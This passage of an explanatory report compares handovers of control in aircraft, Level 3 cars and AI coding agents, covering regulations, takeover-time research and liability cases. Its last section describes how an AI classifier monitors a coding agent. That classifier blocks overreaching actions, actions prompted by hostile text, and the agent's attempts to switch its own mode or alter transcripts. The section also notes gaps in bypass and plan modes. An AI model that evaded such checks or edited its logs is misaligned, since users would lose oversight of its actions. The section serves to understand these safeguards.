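The driver's override is weaker than the one the FAA's order gives an onboard pilot. If the software detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or ignore that input. It may also delay switching off until it has finished an emergency manoeuvre. This is probably safer for an ordinary driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel, but only if the software is right about the collision.

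When the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a more limited mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, a driver might feel the wheel moving and believe that the car was still driving itself. The manufacturer may let the steering assistance fade gradually while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays available.

### The recorder

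Every car with the system has a recorder that stores each activation, takeover request and deactivation, with the reason. It shows whether the driver pressed the off switch or turned the wheel, and whether the car requested a takeover because of a fault or because the driver had unbuckled. It also stores emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops, detected collisions and any occasion when the software suppressed the driver's input.

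Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second, and the software version must be identifiable. If several events happen within the same second, the record must show their order. The order matters because a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in a second. The data must survive a crash and resist tampering. In the 2023 text, the United Nations noted that regulators were considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

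The rule for cars requires a log of handovers, but the FAA's limitations for optionally piloted aircraft require no such log in flight. The entries required for cars show who had control, but not where the driver was looking. An investigator could learn that a driver took the wheel two seconds before a crash without learning whether the driver had seen the lorry ahead.

### Higher speeds and newer rules

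The original regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online record of changes to vehicle rules. Germany had already proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020. GlobalAutoRegs also records that most of the countries that commented were fairly supportive, but that Switzerland objected. The higher limit took effect on 4 January 2023, together with permission to change lanes, and remains the maximum.

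Later amendments have been smaller. One from June 2025 limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess the speed of vehicles approaching from behind, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) shows. In September 2026 a UN working party backed another, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). At least 30 days before approving a car, the approval authority would have to consult the other countries where the system will work. The final vote is due in March 2027.

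A much broader set of rules passed on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules have two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's approvals. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China but has no such mutual recognition. An official quoted by CTV News expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but UN News gave a date about a month after the vote.

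The new rules extend beyond motorway lane keeping. They cover both systems that need a person to take over on request and systems that never do, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If a person is needed, the car must check that they are ready before it transfers control. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, keep an audited safety management system and report incidents once the cars are on the road, according to Gardner (2026), a lawyer writing for the British firm Shoosmiths. Most requirements in Regulation No. 157, by contrast, are detailed rules with numbers.

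Some details of the handover are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal on where the person must have looked before taking over, which treats the mirrors, windows, windscreen and instruments as separate zones. One glance at the speedometer might be enough in some situations but not in others. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also reports that in May 2026 the drafting group still listed changes from automated driving to driver assistance as further work. Regulation No. 157 forbids the car to make that change automatically.

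### How long drivers take

The best-known evidence on how long drivers take to resume control is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. It combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

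Across the results Zhang and colleagues compiled, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages for individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the alarm used sound or vibration instead of only a light. They responded more slowly if they had been holding a phone or other device, or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

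The longest average takeover time, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they evidently took longer because they could. An earlier review found the same pattern with shorter time limits. Drivers given three seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those given seven took 3.04 seconds. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how rushed drivers felt, so a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one.

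*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the newest large review, covers 100 articles and separates the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position from the time they take to make their first deliberate action. The time to get into position doesn't change much between situations, but the time to the first action varies far more. Researchers usually consider that action to have started when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake more than a tenth of the way.

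A driver whose first action is deliberate may still lack good control, having steered too hard or not yet worked out which lanes are free. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the meta-analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality. They add that it used averages, which hide the unusually slow drivers who cause the collisions.

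Results in real cars may also differ from those in simulators. The 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. This average is probably a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would respond while reading a book, because test drivers usually expect to intervene.

### Are ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis. The research that comes closest to measuring good control also supports allowing ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues summarise one review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

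Ten seconds may be too short for the slowest drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to make their first deliberate action, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one such driver in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. But takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A log-normal curve, which has such a tail, would put about one driver in 80 over the limit with the same average and spread. The true shape of the tail is unknown, so these figures only illustrate that an average well under ten seconds can hide a substantial number of drivers who need longer.

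A slow response has less serious consequences under the regulation than in many of the experiments, where the simulated car would hit an obstacle when the time ran out. The regulated car keeps driving during the request, then stops if the driver has not taken over. An unwanted stop on a motorway is dangerous, but much less so than a car with nobody in control.

The regulation gives weaker protection against a driver who takes over too quickly. The car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but the driver can take over after one second by grasping the wheel and looking ahead. The car can check where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic. One of Air France 447's co-pilots also took the controls promptly, and within ten seconds had raised the nose to a dangerous angle.

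Giving every driver more time wouldn't solve this. Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers somewhat more time than they need improves takeovers, but giving them far too much makes takeovers worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a margin. A driver reading in heavy traffic would then get more time than one already watching an empty road. The idea is promising, but it would need separate evidence that the predictions are accurate, and errors would matter most for unusually slow drivers.

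### The cars and their withdrawal

Mercedes-Benz presented its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2021 and offered it on two expensive saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. In Germany it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h. The American version, introduced in late 2023, drove in motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. That version was outside the UN approval system because the United States isn't a party to the 1958 agreement.

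In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, and EVMagz expected the same for the EQS. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. But WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the UN limit. The company is also testing a driverless Level 4 S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

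BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from the revised 7 Series this year, according to S&P Global (2026). Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a business case emerged. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Peugeot, shelved its own system in 2025.

S&P Global puts the price of such a system at €6,000 to €7,000 and says that frequent deactivation disappointed customers. In these accounts, the withdrawals were due to cost and limited usefulness, not crashes, so they are poor evidence that the handover was unsafe. They also provide little evidence that it was safe, because a system limited to certain roads and conditions covers relatively little distance, and rare failures may not have had a chance to appear.

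### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Engineers who want to skip this level object that it encourages drivers to stop paying attention and then depends on their attention at short notice. Better alarms can shorten the response, but the driver still won't know what traffic was doing for the last ten minutes. There is also an economic argument, which is that a Level 3 car must already handle emergencies and stop by itself, so the manufacturer pays for much of the technology of a driverless car while the customer still has to sit behind the wheel. On this view, it would be better to develop and sell a car that never needs to call the driver back.

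Defenders of Level 3 reply that the car, not the driver, handles emergencies such as a vehicle cutting in, and that it stops if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The system is also limited to certain roads, weather and speeds, which makes it much easier to test than one that drives everywhere. A manufacturer can then extend those limits step by step, as the UN did when it raised the maximum speed.

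The defenders have the better case when drivers respond slowly or not at all, at least where the car can reach a safe place to stop. But the regulation's checks on gaze and grip only partly address hasty takeovers, so the critics are more convincing there. A sensible test would interrupt ordinary owners without warning in difficult traffic and measure how well they drive over the next minute.

A carmaker that drops Level 3 may move down to Level 2 rather than up to Level 4. In the United States, Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot in the S-Class with what it calls "Level 2++", in which the software does most of the driving but the driver has to supervise it. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which covers such assistance systems, keeps the driver responsible throughout. Newer UN rules let these systems overtake on motorways without the driver's confirmation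 or hands on the wheel, if the driver is looking ahead.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, criticises this approach in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. It argues that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely makes mistakes, yet remain responsible when it does. This objection weakens the case for skipping Level 3 if the replacement is Level 2++. A supervising driver may have to correct the software immediately, without ten seconds' notice, and the software isn't required to manage alone until the driver responds. Moving back to Level 2++ therefore keeps the emergency handover, which Level 4 would remove, and gives the driver less time.

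## Who is liable when control has changed hands

A Level 2 driver is responsible for the whole journey, but a Level 3 driver may have been legally watching a film until a few seconds before a crash. Such a crash raises three questions, and the party held responsible can differ for each: whether the driver committed an offence, whether the manufacturer should lose its approval, and who pays the people who were hurt.

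Lawmakers and courts have tried three approaches. US aviation law keeps one person responsible for the whole flight. A British law on self-driving cars makes a company responsible while its software is driving. In Florida, a jury divided responsibility for a crash between the driver and Tesla, six years after it happened.

### One person throughout

Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ...", the operation of the aircraft, whoever or whatever is moving the controls. The pilot on board an OPA is therefore responsible for a turn that a colleague on the ground makes, and the pilot in command of the King Air that landed itself near Denver was responsible for that landing.

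The advantage is that everybody knows before take-off who will be responsible. Nobody has to work out afterwards exactly when control changed hands, and neither pilot can assume that responsibility has passed to the other. The rule is also fair as long as the pilot in command can take over, so it fits well with the FAA's requirement for an immediate override.

The rule that makes the pilot in command responsible works poorly when the pilot can't act. An unconscious pilot is still formally the pilot in command, but the FAA would gain nothing by punishing them, and the rule doesn't make anyone else responsible.

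The FAA can fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate for breaking the rule, but courts decide who pays damages. They do so mostly under state law, and they can find an airline, a repair shop or a manufacturer liable for the same crash.

### Responsibility that moves with control

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires a company to take responsibility for how a car drives before the car can legally drive itself. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The Act grew out of recommendations by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform.

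While the software is driving, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. The authorities can't prosecute a user-in-charge for the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information.

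The user-in-charge keeps the duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. They must also stay fit to drive, because they may have to take over.

To hand back control, the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The driver's protection continues for a set period after the demand. A driver who takes control sooner has an ordinary driver's liability from that moment. If the driver ignores the demand, the protection ends when the period runs out. The car must still deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond, but the driver could in principle be prosecuted for what happens next, such as an obstruction if the car stops in a live lane.

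This is much fairer to drivers than holding them responsible throughout. A driver who is legally allowed to read a book shouldn't be convicted for missing a red light while reading it. The weak point is the moment of takeover, when legal responsibility passes to the driver all at once, although they may need several more seconds to understand the traffic.

The protection covers prosecution but not compensation, which falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. That law makes the car's insurer pay when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to sue a software company, and any dispute about what the software did is between two businesses.

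The 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. In 2025 it said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no driver in Britain can rely on the new protection yet.

### Dividing the blame afterwards

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

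McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee and Autopilot therefore shared control, and a law that depended on which mode the car was in would have been hard to apply.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that this defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking. But the victims in *Benavides* weren't in the car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. The judge largely rejected Tesla's argument and sent the main claims of defective design to a jury.

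In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages, meant to make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, because a defendant in Florida generally pays only for its own percentage. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

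The final amount may be lower. Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla counts only its own share, which would bring the total down to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the whole $129 million, which would put the jury's $200 million in punitive damages well within the limit.

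Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

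The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features that it lacked:

- software that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Tesla's supporters reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' association and two other groups joined. They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. They also say braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms, and that a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature but not several more.

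The point about false alarms is a good one, but it applies only to the automatic braking. It does not rebut the claim that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot worked. Aviation regulators routinely attach limits of this kind to certificates, and the UN requires Level 3 cars to enforce them in software.

It is harder to say whether any of these features would have prevented the crash. In its post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. A driver who was reaching for a phone while pressing the accelerator might have crashed in any car. But McGee testified to trusting the technology too much and believing that the car would brake for an obstacle. If the jury accepted that, Autopilot was part of the reason McGee looked away.

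A jury can take account of all this, which a fixed rule can't. But reaching a verdict took more than six years, and neither side could have predicted how the blame would be divided. A manufacturer designing a handover today learns that a jury may find its design partly at fault, but not which features would have been enough to avoid that.

### Switching between a remote pilot and software

Britain's car law has no equivalent for aircraft. *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a Law Commission consultation paper on drones and air taxis, asks whether an aircraft should be allowed to switch between a remote pilot and autonomous flight. The existing rules define only an autonomous "operation", which suggests that a single flight can't be partly autonomous.

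The commissioners made no provisional proposal on switching because they had found almost no discussion of it in the industry. They did say that switching would require the remote pilot to receive a clear signal and a timely transition demand, and the aircraft to keep flying safely if the pilot didn't respond. These conditions closely resemble the ones for cars.

The commissioners provisionally proposed that anyone who monitors an air taxi and can change its course should legally be its remote pilot, even if software does all the flying. On commercial flights, that person would have the responsibilities of an airline captain. The commissioners considered a separate role of "flight supervisor" but thought any line between supervising and piloting would be arbitrary.

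The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (20 May 2026), kept this approach. The commissioners still had too little information about switching to recommend a general change in the law. If the government decides to allow switching, they recommend that the rules set out the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible "before, during and after a transition".

Liability is hard to assign during a transfer of control. At Nogales, the pilot had moved to the second console but could not tell whether it was working. A lost radio link would be another difficult case, because the remote pilot can no longer intervene but has not chosen to give up control. The rules would have to specify whether responsibility stays with that pilot, passes to the operator or depends on why the link failed.

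Current rules for some drones require the operator to assign duties such as avoiding collisions to somebody, even on flights where no remote pilot can intervene. This makes little sense if nobody can steer. The Law Commission recommends instead requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can avoid collisions by itself. It also recommends compulsory flight recorders on autonomous drones and air taxis. These are still only recommendations, and the government's full response is due by May 2027.

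### Damage on the ground

In Britain, section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage it causes on the ground while in flight, taking off or landing. Liability is strict, so the victim can claim without knowing who was flying the aircraft or proving that anyone was careless. The main exception is for victims whose own negligence contributed to the damage.

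The rule dates from 1920, but it works just as well for an aircraft with no pilot, except when the aircraft is leased. Liability passes from the owner to the lessee if the lease is longer than 14 days and the owner doesn't employ any of the crew. An uncrewed aircraft may have no crew at all, so liability could pass to the lessee even if the owner was still running the flights. In 2024 the Law Commission provisionally proposed that liability should pass only if the lease also put the lessee in charge of operating the aircraft.

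Passengers have similar protection. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, an airline must pay for deaths and injuries in an accident up to a limit, which was just under £140,000 per passenger at the time of the consultation. It can avoid paying more than that by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was entirely to blame. Neither rule covers every kind of damage. For instance, the owner of an aircraft destroyed in a mid-air collision would normally have to prove that someone was at fault.

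Most US states don't have strict liability for ground damage, so victims there usually have to prove negligence. Evidence about the handover therefore matters directly to victims, whereas in Britain it matters mainly to the owner's insurer when the insurer tries to recover its payout from a manufacturer.

### Suing over software

Someone who sues a manufacturer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult with something as complicated as an aircraft, and harder with software that has learned from examples, because even an expert may be unable to explain what it did. The Law Commission cites a legal textbook's example of a self-driving car that hits a lamppost. The car may have malfunctioned or correctly swerved to avoid a pedestrian, and the wreck looks the same in both cases.

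Product liability avoids part of this problem because the victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. In Britain, this is governed by the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements a 1985 European directive whose drafters did not have software in mind. It is doubtful whether a downloaded program counts as a "product" under the Act. A producer also has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product, a rule poorly suited to a car that receives new software every month.

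The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with both problems. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the previous rules. Software counts as a product whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or provided as an online service, but free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety.

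The directive also makes it easier to get evidence. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, presumably including the logs of who was in control. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

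The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where the Law Commission began a general review of product liability in 2025. Where it does apply, only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so a cargo company that lost an aeroplane to faulty software would still have to rely on its contracts or prove negligence.

### Four seconds after a handover

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 108 km/h (67 mph). It detects roadworks and asks the driver to take over. Six seconds later the driver puts down a book and takes the wheel. Four seconds after that, the car hits a maintenance lorry sticking out into the lane, and a worker is badly hurt.

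The car was 120 metres from the lorry when the driver took control. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needed 75 metres to stop. That left 45 metres, or one and a half seconds, for the driver to see the lorry, understand that it was in the way and start braking. A driver who needed one second more would have hit the lorry at about 68 km/h.

If the law treated drivers like pilots in command, this driver would be responsible for the crash and for everything the car did beforehand. Investigators would only need to know who the designated driver was and whether that person behaved reasonably. The log of the handover wouldn't change who was responsible, but it would be the driver's best defence because it would show how little time the driver had.

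Under the British Act, the driver lost protection on taking the wheel and could face prosecution for the driving in those four seconds. A court would compare that driving with what it would expect of a careful and competent driver, and one and a half seconds might well be too little time even for such a driver. The regulator could also ask the company why the car hadn't issued its request earlier. If the car had instead hit the lorry four seconds after the request, while the driver was still reading, the authorities couldn't have prosecuted the driver for the car's driving.

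A Florida jury could hold both the company and the driver responsible. If it awarded the worker $10 million and assigned 33% of the blame to the company, as in *Benavides*, the company would pay $3.3 million and the driver would owe $6.7 million. If the driver could pay only $1 million, the worker would receive $4.3 million. Under the British and EU product rules, a worker who proved a defect could collect the full amount from the company.

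| Approach | Who is responsible | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person throughout | The driver | Who the driver was, and what the driver could have seen and done |
| Responsibility moves with control | The driver for the last four seconds, the company for the driving before them | Exact times of the request, the takeover and the crash |
| Divided afterwards | The driver and the company, in shares | The same times, plus the car's design, its warnings and what the driver believed |

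If a parcel plane in Britain had hit the worker four seconds after a remote pilot took over from the software, the plane's owner would be liable regardless of what the log showed.

For everyone else, the case can depend on the log. The UN rules require a Level 3 car's recorder to be accurate to one second, which is a quarter of the time at issue here. The manufacturer also usually has better access to the data than the victim. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the seconds before the crash, and an expert they hired recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, and later objected to how the court had let the jury hear about the data.

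Even a good log may not settle who is liable. In another fatal crash, a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. McGee's foot was also on the accelerator. The NTSB's finding establishes that the Texas driver was controlling the speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal or whether a better design would have ignored it.

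### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, where public discussion was more about the pilots' mistakes than about the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

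Software tends to hand over control when conditions are already bad, so a person is often formally in control during the last few seconds before a crash. A law that assigns liability to whoever is in control at each moment could even reward a company for handing over just before a crash, unless it also holds the company responsible for the timing of the handover.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

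But Vasquez had been looking at a phone when the job was to watch the road. The best reply to Elish starts from cases like this. Somebody has to be ready to step in, and people watch more carefully if they know they will be held responsible. If the law excused everyone who was merely supervising a machine, it would weaken that incentive, and more people might die.

Blaming a person doesn't always protect the company. The Florida jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Lawyers seeking compensation usually prefer to sue a company because it has more money than a pilot or a driver. For this reason, the Law Commission expects few claims against pilots. Elish's argument is therefore much stronger for criminal charges, lost licences and ruined reputations than for damages.

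The reply works only if the person could have done something. Vasquez could have looked up, and McGee could have left the phone on the floor. The driver in the motorway example put down the book and took the wheel when asked, but then had only a second and a half to act. Convicting that driver wouldn't make the next driver react any faster, but penalising a company that asked too late might lead it to ask sooner.

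## AI agents whose autonomy changes while they run

Drivers of Level 3 cars may have little time to take over, but they get a warning. Someone using an AI agent can pass control back and forth many times in an hour, and some of the changes are easy to miss. The best-documented examples are coding agents, which write software by editing files, running commands and using the internet on the user's behalf. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

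### Permission modes in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines what the agent can do without asking the user. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes six:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and propose changes, but not edit the source code |
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing |
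| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in its working folder |
| Auto | Most things, after a second AI model has checked the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what manual mode allows or the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with almost no checks |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect unfamiliar systems or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. Current versions of Claude Code normally start in this mode in interactive use.

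The user can change the mode mid-task by pressing Shift+Tab, and a status bar shows the current mode. Switching to auto mode this way needs no confirmation. Some approval requests also let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode in one step, which hands over later commands too. Bypass mode is harder to reach, because the user has to enable it when starting the program and accept a warning the first time. Once enabled, it comes just before auto mode in the Shift+Tab sequence, so a user who is trying to reach auto mode and stops one press early ends up with almost no checks.

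Administrators can forbid auto or bypass mode throughout an organisation, and a session already in auto mode leaves it when the new setting arrives. A settings file inside a project can't turn on either mode, so shared code can't loosen the controls on another person's computer this way. Anthropic doesn't want the agent to change its own mode, so the classifier blocks its attempts to type into Claude Code's interface.

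The software also hands control back automatically. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. In a run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code asks a terminal user in auto mode first. It refuses the command if it gets no answer within two minutes, which is usually a far safer fallback than stopping a car on a motorway.

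If the user changes mode while the classifier is still checking an action, and the new mode wouldn't have required that check, Claude Code discards the verdict and normally asks the user instead. With this rule, Anthropic has dealt with one hazard that resembles the US Army's Shadow crash, in which a control station sent a landing drone a command left over from another aircraft.

Other combinations of modes can cause mode confusion. If a terminal user has enabled bypass mode and then switches to plan mode, the agent is still instructed not to edit anything, but Claude Code no longer blocks it from doing so. Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. Those rules apply again in manual mode, so a user who switches from auto to manual to watch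 a delicate task more closely may leave these commands with less checking than before.

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer and lists the actions that the classifier recently blocked. The classifier also stops the agent from altering the transcripts, except in bypass mode, which has no classifier. After an accident, an investigator would want to know which mode was on when the agent acted, just as the recorder in a Level 3 car records whether the person or the car was driving. The investigator would also want to know whether the user had read a request before approving it, but a log of approvals can't record that.

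### Approval, reach, time and attention

A permission mode mainly controls which actions need approval. An agent's autonomy also depends on what it can access, how long it runs unattended and how closely people monitor it, and each of these can change while the mode stays the same.

Engineers can run an agent in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts the files and websites the agent can use. An agent in bypass mode inside a sealed sandbox may be able to do less damage than one in manual mode with the password to a company's customer database. The user can also widen the agent's access during a task, for instance by letting it read files outside its working folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also combines approval modes with a sandbox (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

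The time an agent spends in auto mode doesn't show how closely its user is supervising it. Two people can each leave an agent in auto mode for 40 minutes while one reads along and the other is at lunch. The UN requires a Level 3 car to check that its driver is awake, but a coding agent's permission mode stays the same whether or not the user is in the room. Anyone who proposes to certify agents by autonomy level has to decide whether to measure time in auto mode, user attention, or both.

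An agent's autonomy varies more with its user than with its task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers on how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, differences between activities explained 2.1%, and neither explained the remaining 70%. An employer who knows that an agent is writing tests therefore still doesn't know whether its user is checking each step.

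### How users' habits change

The most detailed data on real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also randomly sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but they could look at each action only in isolation. Because of privacy constraints, they couldn't inspect the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

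People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

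This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. If a turn contains ten actions, a beginner who approves each one has ten chances to stop a mistake. An experienced user interrupts about one turn in 11, and may do so only after the damage is done. Which of them is safer depends on how carefully each one checks the agent's actions, and usage data can't show that. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

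Experience may not have caused the change either. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to it. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

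In the sample of customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. But only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

The study covers one company's models, and the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software development, where people can test the result before they use it. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so the figures show how people opted out of a strict default and can't show how people behave now that most start in auto mode.

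### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, when Anthropic began to make auto mode the default, it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users had approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of such fatigue, since most requests are probably for harmless commands.

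Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the boredom of remote pilots who watch a screen for hours.

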